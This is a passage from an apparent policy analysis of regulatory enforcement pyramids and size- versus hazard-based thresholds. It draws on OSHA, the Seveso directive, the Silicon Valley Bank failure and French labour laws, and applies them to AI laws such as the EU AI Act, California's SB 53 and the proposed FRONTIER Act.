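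Large firms can sometimes do part of the regulator's work. Gunningham notes that many small chemical firms depend on trade with large ones, which can make higher standards a condition of doing business. Small AI companies that rent access to a larger developer's model are in a similar position, because the developer can withdraw that access.

### Advice and penalties in American workplaces

OSHA's On-Site Consultation Program offers small and medium-sized businesses free, confidential advice, separately from its inspections. A business can request a visit from a consultant, who usually works for a state agency or university. The consultant points out hazards and suggests how to fix them, but doesn't issue fines. In return, the employer must agree to correct any serious hazard by a set date. If it refuses, the consultant can refer the case to OSHA's inspectors.

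This separation addresses the fear that British small firms described. Pilots have a similar option, since they can report near misses to NASA instead of their regulator. The offer is conditional, though, and an employer who learns about a deadly machine through a confidential visit can't leave it running.

OSHA also rewards good employers. Its SHARP scheme recognises small firms with strong safety programmes, and its Voluntary Protection Programs do something similar for workplaces of any size. Members get publicity and fewer routine inspections, although OSHA still investigates accidents and complaints. On his website, Braithwaite recommends adding a "pyramid of supports" like this to the pyramid of sanctions, so that leading firms can raise standards and help lagging firms catch up.

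Braithwaite (2002) argues in *Rewards and Regulation* that rewards work less well in regulation than in markets, because firms are more likely to play games with a regulator than with a competitor. The Voluntary Protection Programs show why this is a concern. In 2009 GAO found that some workplaces had stayed in the programme after fatal accidents, and that OSHA did too little to check that members still deserved their status. A scheme that reduces inspections can leave the regulator knowing less about the firms it trusts most.

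OSHA reduces its fines for smaller employers. In 2025 the maximum fine was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. That July, OSHA extended its largest reduction for size, 70 per cent, from employers with up to 10 workers to those with up to 25. The table shows the maximum fine for a serious violation after each reduction.

| Number of employees | Reduction for size | Fine after the reduction |
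|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 70 per cent | $4,965 |
| 26 to 100 | 30 per cent | $11,585 |
| 101 to 250 | 10 per cent | $14,895 |
| More than 250 | None | $16,550 |

Employers could also get 20 per cent off a penalty for a clean record and 15 per cent off for fixing a hazard immediately. Both discounts fit Scholz's theory well, because they widen the gap between the penalties for cooperative and uncooperative firms. The size discount doesn't do this, because a small firm gets it whether or not it cooperates.

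There is still a good case for reducing small firms' fines. Even after the reduction, a firm with 20 workers pays about $250 per worker, compared with about $8 at a firm with 2,000. A full fine might close a small business that made an honest mistake. But an unguarded saw is just as dangerous in a small workshop as in a large one. Small firms are also more likely to be unable to pay court-awarded damages, so the threat of a lawsuit deters them less, and cutting their fines weakens the other main deterrent.

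The best evidence that inspections work comes from California, where the state's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In a 2012 study in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Because the selection was random, the two groups should have differed in little else. This avoids a problem with the studies of Responsible Care, where companies chose for themselves whether to join.

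Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. The economists found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales or put firms out of business. They estimated that each inspection saved employers and workers about $355,000 in medical costs and lost wages over five years, far more than the typical fine.

The study tested inspections as a whole, in which an inspector gives advice, sets deadlines and may impose fines, so we can't tell from it how much each part contributed. In *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, Scholz and Gray used data on manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985 to predict that 10 per cent more inspections with penalties would cut accidents by 2 per cent. The probability of a penalty and its size also had different effects, which wouldn't happen if firms cared only about their average expected fine.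 Scholz and Gray think inspections work partly by drawing managers' attention to safety. If so, a modest fine can have a larger effect than its cost to the firm would suggest.

These were injuries that employers saw fairly often and paid for through insurance, so the results say less about rare catastrophes.

### The European AI Office's pyramid

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has nearly a full pyramid of regulatory tools, from guidance to fines. It oversees developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. The Commission started at the base of the pyramid by publishing its guidelines and the code of practice in July 2025, and developers' duties took effect that August. The Office's enforcement powers, including fines, began only on 2 August 2026, which gave developers a year to learn the rules.

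Signing the code is voluntary, but it has advantages. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories followed the code, while other developers could expect more requests for information. It may also consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Scholz recommends that regulators treat cooperative and uncooperative firms differently in this way. Meta still refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

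The next steps are compulsory, though the Office can start with an informal discussion before it demands documents or evaluates a model, either itself or through independent experts. The Commission can ask a developer to fix a breach or reduce a serious risk, and it can make a developer's promises binding. Its strongest measures are restricting a model or having it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer, including for refusing to provide information, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

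So far the Office has not used fines. This isn't evidence of weakness yet, because the Commission can fine a developer only after sharing its preliminary findings and hearing the developer's reply. A more useful early test may be whether the Office investigates the Hugging Face break-in using its powers to demand documents and appoint experts, which would let it go well beyond OpenAI's account.

Unlike OSHA's sliding scale, the maximum fine can take a larger share of revenue from small developers than from large ones. For a company with €20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum is €600 million, or 3 per cent. For one with €30 million, roughly the size of Mistral in mid-2025, it is €15 million, or half its revenue. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum for a late document. But a small company may not be sure of that, and might hesitate to report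 its own mistakes.

### What American regulators lack

American regulators have far fewer options between advising a developer and suing it. Under California's SB 53, a state office receives reports of serious incidents, and the attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't let officials order a developer to fix a fault by a certain date, run another test or delay a release.

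| Step | Workplace safety | European AI Office | American AI regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Free consultation | Guidelines and the code of practice | Voluntary testing and standards |
| Finding out | Inspections | Demands for documents; model evaluations | Incident reports in some states; Federal Trade Commission inquiries |
| Ordering a repair | Citation with a deadline | Requests for fixes; binding commitments | Mostly through court cases and settlements |
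| Fines | Up to $165,514 a violation | Up to 3 per cent of revenue or €15 million | Up to $1 million a violation under SB 53 |
| Stopping the activity | Court order in cases of imminent danger | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | No routine power |

The Federal Trade Commission comes closest to having middle steps. It can demand documents, negotiate a settlement that requires a company to change its practices, and seek penalties if the company violates the settlement. But its job is to stop unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could punish a developer more easily for lying about a safety test than for running a bad one.

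After the Hugging Face break-in, an American regulator with a full enforcement pyramid could have asked for OpenAI's logs in July, required an independent investigation in August, and ordered better controls before the company resumed its riskiest training. Instead, OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and restart. California sued in November, four months after the break-in, and a lawsuit of that size can take years. A federal bill would introduce emergency orders, which would strengthen the top of the pyramid but not its middle.

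A $1 million penalty is trivial for OpenAI, and closing the company over an ordinary breach would be politically impossible. The company's lawyers can see this as easily as the owners of an Australian television station could. A regulator could more easily defend an order to complete a particular test before the next release, and the delay might cost the developer more than the fine.

The federal testing body that examines frontier models is a little like OSHA's consultants, since it offers free expertise and doesn't issue fines. But it has mostly worked with leading developers, which already have large safety teams. A ten-person company that modifies a powerful model would probably gain more from its help.

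A small company would need different rules from a frontier developer. Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulation of frontier AI start with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe, combined with close oversight, and add specific rules as knowledge improves. They assume that frontier developers can cope with the uncertainty that broad principles create. A small company with no lawyers often can't, and would do better with a short list of tests and someone to call when it doesn't understand them.

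OSHA can be lenient with small employers because a small workshop usually endangers only a few people. The number of employees is a much poorer guide to how much harm an AI company could do. A ten-person AI company may deserve free advice and a lower fine for late paperwork, but if its model can help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator has as little time to try persuasion before resorting to coercion as it would with OpenAI.

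## Duties tiered by size and by hazard in other industries

A tier is a class of firms or sites with the same duties. OSHA's discount on fines depends on an employer's size, but in some industries a small firm can be much more dangerous than a large one. Tiers based on size spare firms for which compliance would cost a large share of revenue. Tiers based on hazard concentrate rules and inspectors where an accident could do the most harm.

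### What a $2 million duty costs

Suppose a law requires every firm in an industry to keep a safety team and pay for a yearly audit, and this costs $2 million a year whatever the firm's size. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a firm with revenue of $10 billion, but 20 per cent for one with $10 million, and probably more than its whole profit. The smaller firm may close or sell itself to a larger rival, leaving customers with fewer firms to choose from.

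This argument depends on the cost being fixed. If the law instead requires a test of every batch, a firm that makes ten times as many batches pays ten times as much, and the small firm is at no particular disadvantage.

Neither percentage measures how dangerous a firm is. The $10 million firm might print greeting cards, or it might store chlorine beside a school. The $10 billion firm might run supermarkets or oil refineries. If the duty would prevent an average of $50,000 of harm a year at the card printer and $5 million at the chlorine firm, exempting the printer would save a net $1.95 million a year, while exempting the chlorine firm would lose a net $3 million. Yet the two firms have the same revenue and would find the duty equally hard to afford. If the government wants the chlorine firm to survive, it would do better to help pay for the audit than to waive it.

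### Tonnes of chlorine

In 1976 a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound. The European Union's rules on major industrial accidents are still known by the town's name. The current version, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), tiers duties almost purely by hazard. It sorts sites by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold, regardless of the operator's revenue or staff numbers.

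A lower-tier site must notify the authorities and have a written policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier site must also produce a detailed safety report and an emergency plan. Inspections are normally no more than one year apart at upper-tier sites and three years apart at lower-tier sites, according to Parltrack's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*.

Each substance has its own pair of thresholds, and some have several pairs. The table gives the thresholds for ammonium nitrate, which farmers use as fertiliser and miners use in explosives.

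| Form of ammonium nitrate | Lower tier starts at (tonnes) | Upper tier starts at (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fertilisers that can keep decomposing once they start | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Fertiliser grade | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Technical grade | 350 | 2,500 |
| Rejected material, and fertilisers that fail a detonation test | 10 | 50 |

A warehouse could hold 4,000 tonnes of the first kind of ammonium nitrate without entering either tier, but 50 tonnes of rejects would put it in the upper tier. The EU added the strict limits for rejects after reject ammonium nitrate exploded at a factory in Toulouse in 2001 and killed about 30 people.

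Many sites hold several substances, each in a quantity below its own threshold. The directive deals with this by adding up fractions. A site belongs to a tier if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

where each *q* is the quantity of a substance on the site and each *Q* is the quantity at which that substance alone would put the site in the tier. The operator makes the calculation separately for dangers to health, dangers of fire and explosion, and dangers to the environment, so a poison and an explosive don't automatically add together.

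Chlorine and bromine are both poisonous to breathe, so they do. The directive sets the thresholds for chlorine at 10 and 25 tonnes, and for bromine at 20 and 100. A site with 8 tonnes of chlorine and 12 of bromine is below the lower threshold for each, but the sums are:

lower tier: 8/10 + 12/20 = 1.4

upper tier: 8/25 + 12/100 = 0.44

The site is therefore in the lower tier. If it expands to 20 tonnes of chlorine and 30 of bromine, the upper-tier sum becomes 20/25 + 30/100 = 1.1, and it moves to the upper tier, even though it is below the upper threshold for each substance. Without the formula, an operator could keep just under the limit for each of ten poisons and avoid the rules.

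Tonnage is still only a proxy for danger. It doesn't account for whether a tank is beside a hospital or in a desert, or how careful its operator is, so safety reports and inspections have to cover these factors. The proxy works fairly well because anyone can measure a stock of chlorine before an accident, and chemists know roughly how much harm a tonne of it can do.

### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

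American banking rules rely much more on size. Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, defended this approach in Senate testimony, objecting to applying policies designed for the largest banks to "smaller, less risky, and less complex banks" (Bowman, 2026). Small banks are often less risky, and the failure of a very large one can damage the whole financial system, so a bank's total assets are some indication of its hazard. But a medium-sized bank can also be very risky.

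After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion of assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed apply such standards to banks with at least $100 billion. The Fed responded in 2019 by sorting banks into four categories, a system it called tailoring, with the lightest standards for banks just over $100 billion. The categories also took account of indicators such as foreign business and short-term funding from financial markets, but none of the indicators directly measured what a bank would lose if interest rates rose.

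Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as they deposited money, mostly in accounts too large for federal deposit insurance to cover fully. The bank put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. California's regulator closed it that day.

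The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review, published that April, gives four causes. SVB's directors and managers failed to manage its risks. Supervisors didn't fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become. When they did find problems, they didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough. Finally, the lighter standards and a less assertive supervisory policy hindered effective supervision. In a covering letter, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" by the bank.

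The review shows how a size tier can go wrong. In 2018 the Fed also raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which kept SVB in the lower tier for at least three more years. Scheduled hours of supervision fell by over 40 per cent from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing fast. The standard measure of stable funding for banks in that tier made SVB look safe because it counted large uninsured accounts as reliable deposits.

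When Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) moved into a higher supervisory tier in February 2021, its team of supervisors grew from about 8 people to 20. But the new team inherited satisfactory ratings from the old one, which made it harder to downgrade the bank. The bank's first downgrade since at least 2017 came in August 2022.

### Would the old rules have saved it?

The answer depends partly on the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis. SVB was not yet subject to it. The Federal Reserve calculated that under the pre-2019 rules, the bank would have been about $8 billion short in December 2022 and $14 billion short in February 2023. The bank would have had to act, and supervisors would have had a clear breach to pursue.

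An extra $14 billion would have covered only a tenth of the $140 billion in withdrawals over two days, though a bank with stronger finances might never have suffered the run. The full rule would also have applied to SVB only because its foreign exposure exceeded $10 billion, and the Fed concedes that the bank might have stayed below that threshold to avoid the rule. Bankregblog's *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks* notes that most other banks with more than $50 billion in assets faced a version about 70 per cent as demanding. The Fed's figures suggest that SVB would have met that lower requirement until it failed.

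The old capital rules would have made SVB count $1.9 billion of unrealised losses, cutting its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent, still well above the minimum. The Fed would also have run its own stress test on SVB every year from 2020, whereas the new rules scheduled the first for 2024. But the harshest scenario in the Fed's 2022 test assumed that interest rates would fall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, so that test would have missed the main danger.

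The economist Paul Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that the 2018 law had nothing to do with the failure. He argued that SVB's ordinary regulatory reports already showed it was probably insolvent, so supervisors didn't need a more complex rule to see the problem. The law firm Davis Polk, which advises banks, points out that a separate report by the Fed's inspector general blamed tailoring for weaker supervision only while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion of assets. But according to a letter to Bowman on the Senate Banking Committee's website, both official reports faulted the 2019 rule.

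Bowman commissioned a new review from Starling, an outside firm, because the Federal Reserve considered the first one rushed and too narrow. She summarised its preliminary findings in September 2026 without releasing the full report. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022. It attributed their delay partly to a culture in which staff felt safer doing nothing unless they were certain, and said the 2018 changes were not the cause. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the review of trying to "rewrite history". She had already questioned the choice of Starling because of its links to Randal Quarles, who ran supervision when the Fed relaxed the rules. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers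 aren't so sure* reported that some policy analysts also doubted Starling's independence.

These findings conflict less than the politicians' views do, because they cover different periods. By March 2022 SVB had been in the upper tier for a year, so Starling may be right that the 2018 changes did not cause the delays after that date. The inspector general's criticism concerns the years before, when the bank was growing quickly under light supervision. We can't tell whether earlier attention would have saved SVB, since supervisors were also slow once they had more staff and stricter rules. The Fed warned in its own review that blame is hard to apportion after a single failure.

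Since then, American regulators have moved to tighten some rules and loosen others. In March 2026 they proposed that certain large banks count unrealised gains and losses on some securities in their capital, which would address one of SVB's weaknesses, according to EIN Presswire's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*. But the Fed also plans to raise the size thresholds for tougher standards, as Berry (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*.

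### Stopping at 49 employees

A threshold also gives firms a reason to stay just below it. Suppose the $2 million duty begins at revenue of $100 million, and firms keep 10 per cent of revenue as profit before paying for it. A firm just under the line makes almost $10 million. At $105 million it would make $10.5 million, less the $2 million, or $8.5 million. Its revenue has to pass $120 million before it makes more than it did just below the line, so a firm that expects to grow only a little may prefer to stay below it.

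In France, many labour laws, such as the duty to set up a works council, have applied to firms with 50 or more employees. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but if hiring a fiftieth worker adds large costs, firms bunch at 49 and leave a gap just above. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate how costly the laws must be to produce the pattern they saw. Using a model in which abler managers run larger firms, they found that the laws were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, or about €46,000 a year for a firm with 50 workers and a wage bill of €2 million.

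The damage to the economy is harder to estimate. In an earlier version of the study, Garicano and colleagues estimated it at less than 1 per cent of national income if wages can adjust, and more than 5 per cent if they can't fall. Workers lost the most in both cases. Small firms gained, probably because their larger competitors hired fewer people, which lowered wages. These estimates cover only the laws' costs, and a works council may also have benefits that a model of wages and output leaves out.

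Bunching is less worrying under a hazard tier than under a size tier. A site that cuts its chlorine from 11 tonnes to 9 to avoid the Seveso rules becomes a little safer, which is partly what the rules are for, whereas a firm that holds its revenue at $99 million to stay in a lower size tier does not. The chlorine site may need more frequent deliveries, however, which would move some of the danger onto the roads.

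### Making thresholds harder to game

The simplest remedy for bunching is to phase in the duty as the firm grows. If the $2 million cost rose evenly between $100 million and $200 million of revenue, each extra $1 million of sales would bring $100,000 of profit and only $20,000 of new compliance cost, so the firm would have no reason to stop growing. Many duties are hard to divide this way, because part of an emergency plan, for example, is of little use. But a law can add whole duties one at a time, such as incident reports at one size and outside audits at a larger one.

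Phasing in duties is riskier, although it gives a firm that has just crossed the threshold time to hire people and build systems. SVB met the conditions for the upper tier's rules in June 2021, became subject to the new liquidity standards a year later, and failed before its first stress test by the Fed. A long transition suits a bank that grows by 5 per cent a year much better than one that triples in two years. Lawmakers could shorten the transition for fast-growing firms or require firms to start preparing at, say, 80 per cent of the threshold.

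Look-back periods stop a firm from escaping duties by shrinking briefly on the day the regulator measures it. The Fed, for example, averages a bank's assets over four quarters. But an average lags behind rapid growth. A bank with assets of $70 billion, $90 billion, $110 billion and $130 billion in successive quarters averages $100 billion, so it reaches a $100 billion threshold only when its assets are already 30 per cent above it. Using the higher of the average and the latest figure would catch both firms that shrink briefly and firms that grow rapidly, but it would also include some firms after a temporary spike. The Seveso rules go further and count the largest quantity of a hazardous substance likely to be on the site at any one time.

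A firm can also avoid a size threshold by splitting itself up. Three companies with $40 million of revenue each would fall below a $100 million threshold even if the same people owned all of them. Bank regulators prevent this by adding up the assets of the whole group, so SVB couldn't have avoided the rules by dividing itself into three subsidiaries. If the purpose is to spare firms that can't afford compliance, counting affiliates makes sense because a rich parent can pay. If the purpose is to limit hazard, whether to count them depends on whether their dangers combine. Panic can spread from a bank to its sister company, but a leak from one chlorine tank won't cause a leak from another 100 kilometres away. The Seveso rules therefore count everything one operator holds on a site, and deal separately with neighbouring sites where an accident at one could make an accident at the other more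 likely or more serious.

Inflation causes the opposite problem, since it pushes firms over a fixed line without any real growth. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, a firm with $75 million of revenue reaches $100 million in about ten years while selling the same amount. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026) reports that two banking associations want the Fed to adjust its thresholds automatically. They represent the banks that would benefit, but the argument is sound for a tier meant to limit the burden on small firms. It doesn't apply to physical hazards, because inflation doesn't change how poisonous ten tonnes of chlorine are.

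All these remedies rely on a formula, and any formula will misjudge some firms. A regulator with the power to move an individual firm up a tier can correct such mistakes, and firms gain less from staying just below a threshold if the regulator can override it. The drawbacks are that firms can't predict their duties and officials could use the power to favour one competitor over another. Written criteria and a right of appeal would reduce both dangers.

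Officials may also be reluctant to use such a power. The Fed had discretion over banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, but it found in its review that supervisors didn't want to seem to be applying large-bank standards to smaller banks early. A law could make inaction harder by requiring the regulator to review any firm that grows by more than half in a year, and then either move it to a higher tier or publish its reasons for not doing so. SVB probably grew that fast while it was still in the lower tier.

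## Size and hazard thresholds in AI law

AI laws tier duties by both hazard and size. They use training compute as a rough sign of how dangerous a model might be, much as the Seveso rules use the amount of chlorine held at a site. American laws also set thresholds for revenue or spending, so that only richer developers bear the most expensive duties.

### Who the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers, with the higher one for those with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the higher tier if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, whatever the developer's size. A developer can try to show that its model is less dangerous than this suggests. The European Commission can also move a model below the threshold into the higher tier, for example because of its abilities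 or number of users. Small developers are not exempt, but the Act calls for simpler ways for them to comply, and the code of practice lets small and mid-sized firms ask the AI Office for support.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer above that line is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's definitions. Illinois's SB 315 is closely related to both, but it is the only one of the three that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

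Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a draft they had published in June, the Great American AI Act, which used California's $500 million threshold. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms the draft would have covered. The July bill replaced that threshold with two tests of revenue and spending (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In the table, each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

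| Law and tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers that offer such a model in the EU | Keep technical documentation; inform firms that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or of models that the Commission designates | Notify the Commission; test the model; assess and reduce its risks; report serious incidents; protect it from theft |
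| California SB 53: frontier developers | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents; protect whistleblowers |
| California SB 53: large frontier developers | Those with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same two tiers as in California | Broadly the same duties, though large developers must also register with the state |
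| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Broadly similar duties, plus third-party audits |
| FRONTIER Act: frontier developers | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| FRONTIER Act: large | Those with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an outside auditor every year |
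| FRONTIER Act: very large | Those with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Hire a government-licensed body to assess continually whether the precautions are good enough |

The federal bill provides for two kinds of outside check. A large developer's yearly auditor checks whether the firm has followed its own framework, so a firm with a weak framework could pass if the framework met the government's minimum requirements. A very large developer is examined by a licensed body, which must judge whether the framework is adequate. This body must report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and the developer can't see a draft first and suppress it. The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which will be hard to apply because nobody can yet measure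 that risk.

The next table compares deadlines and penalties in the EU, California, New York and the federal bill. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | When a developer must report an incident | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
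| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million a violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million a violation for each day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Frameworks and yearly audits a year after enactment |

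Because the federal bill's penalty accrues daily, a developer that withheld a required document for 30 days would risk $30 million under the bill, compared with $1 million in California.

The laws also differ on what counts as an incident. In California, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. The federal bill has no such condition, so the Hugging Face break-in, which California officials put below their threshold, would probably have been a reportable loss of control. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer's lawyers could argue about what it means.

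The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes one power that applies regardless of the size tiers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and appeal to the courts. The government could therefore act against a dangerous model from a developer with hardly any sales, as long as the model was above 10^26 FLOP.

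### One model, two developers

Suppose two developers have trained the same model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Last year one had revenue of $400 million and the other $600 million, so only the second is a large frontier developer under California's SB 53. The table shows how the law applies to each, based on Nelson Mullins' guide, *California SB 53*.

| Duty | Developer with $400 million | Developer with $600 million |
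|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None required | Must publish one and follow it |
| Report with each new model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to get in touch | The same, plus its assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and how far outsiders took part |
| Risks from using the model internally | No report | A summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
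| Critical safety incidents | Must report within 15 days or 24 hours | The same |
| False statements | Must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or how it manages them | The same, and must not mislead it about whether it follows its framework |
| Whistleblowers | Must not punish staff who report serious dangers | The same, plus an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates to the person who used it |
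| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million a violation |

The last row is the most surprising because the smaller developer has to report incidents and tell the truth about its risks, but Nelson Mullins' account of the penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers. The duty to report is weak if there is no penalty for staying silent, though the state might be able to use its general law against unfair business practices instead. Employees also have some protection, since National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) notes that a whistleblower who wins a case can recover legal fees.

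The two models are equally dangerous, yet only one developer has to report regularly to the state on internal risks. The exemption saves the other developer the expense of writing a framework, assessing risks and setting up a reporting channel, and a firm with $400 million of revenue may still be losing money. But summarizing risks that the developer already knows about costs little compared with training the model. Waiving this duty is odd because the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

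California's law also leaves a gap when a developer grows quickly, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would stay in the lower tier until January 2028. Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its tier in much the same way. The federal bill applies its test to the previous 36 months at the start of every month, and gives a developer 90 days to comply after it first qualifies. It adds up revenue and spending over that period instead of averaging them, so a developer that spent $1 billion in a single year could qualify straight away.

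Both developers in the example would be "large" under the federal bill if each had spent $1 billion on AI over three years, so the difference between them would disappear. But a developer must meet both a revenue and a spending threshold to count as large, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier, with no framework or audit required.

### Compute and its blind spots

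The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, unlike its future revenue or what the finished model will be able to do. Compute is also hard to hide, because a large run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Like Anderljung and colleagues, they want compute used only as a first filter, not to decide which precautions a developer must take.

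More models exceed the compute thresholds every year. By June 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. It listed xAI's Grok 3, released that February, among the first above 10^26. These figures are estimates, since developers rarely publish their compute, and the number of models above each threshold has surely grown since. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

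Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, see this growth as a reason to abandon compute thresholds. They recall a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters. Two years later this would have caught nearly every developer with a competitive model. (Parameters are not the same thing as compute, but the comparison illustrates how quickly a fixed number can date.)

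Whether this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If it marks the point at which a model might help somebody build a weapon, the hundredth model to cross it is as dangerous as the first. If it is meant to identify the few developers at the frontier, it should rise as the frontier advances. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far, such as a tenth of its size, would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

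Efficiency gains cause the opposite problem, because they let capable models fall below a threshold. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that needed 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in the first year would need only 4 × 10^25 two years later, well under the American threshold, with the same abilities. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a more capable one, has a similar effect, because most of the compute went into the older model. Training compute also excludes the computation done when a model is used. A developer can let a finished model work on a problem for hours, or run many copies of it together, and get better results than its training compute would suggest.

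The federal bill handles the rising number of models better than it handles efficiency. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of better algorithms and hardware, but could only raise them. If efficient models below 10^26 FLOP became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes. The EU's power to designate individual models is a better design, provided officials are willing to use it.

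### What $100 million of training buys

Some lawmakers base thresholds on training cost. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. The amendments replaced this threshold with one based on revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful systems. It covers a system only if the compute used to train it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

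The argument for a cost threshold is that officials don't have to revise it as chips get cheaper. A threshold of $100 million still covers only developers that can raise that much, and start-ups with less money stay exempt. Cost also shows what a developer can afford before it has any customers.

A threshold set in dollars allows more compute as prices fall, which is a weakness if the concern is danger. At 10^15 operations a second, a single chip would need about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 FLOP. At $2 an hour that costs $56 million, so the model would cross California's threshold but not the Kill Switch Act's $100 million one. At that price, a developer could use up to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and stay under $100 million. If the price fell to $1 an hour, it could use 3.6 × 10^26 and train a more capable model without entering the tier.

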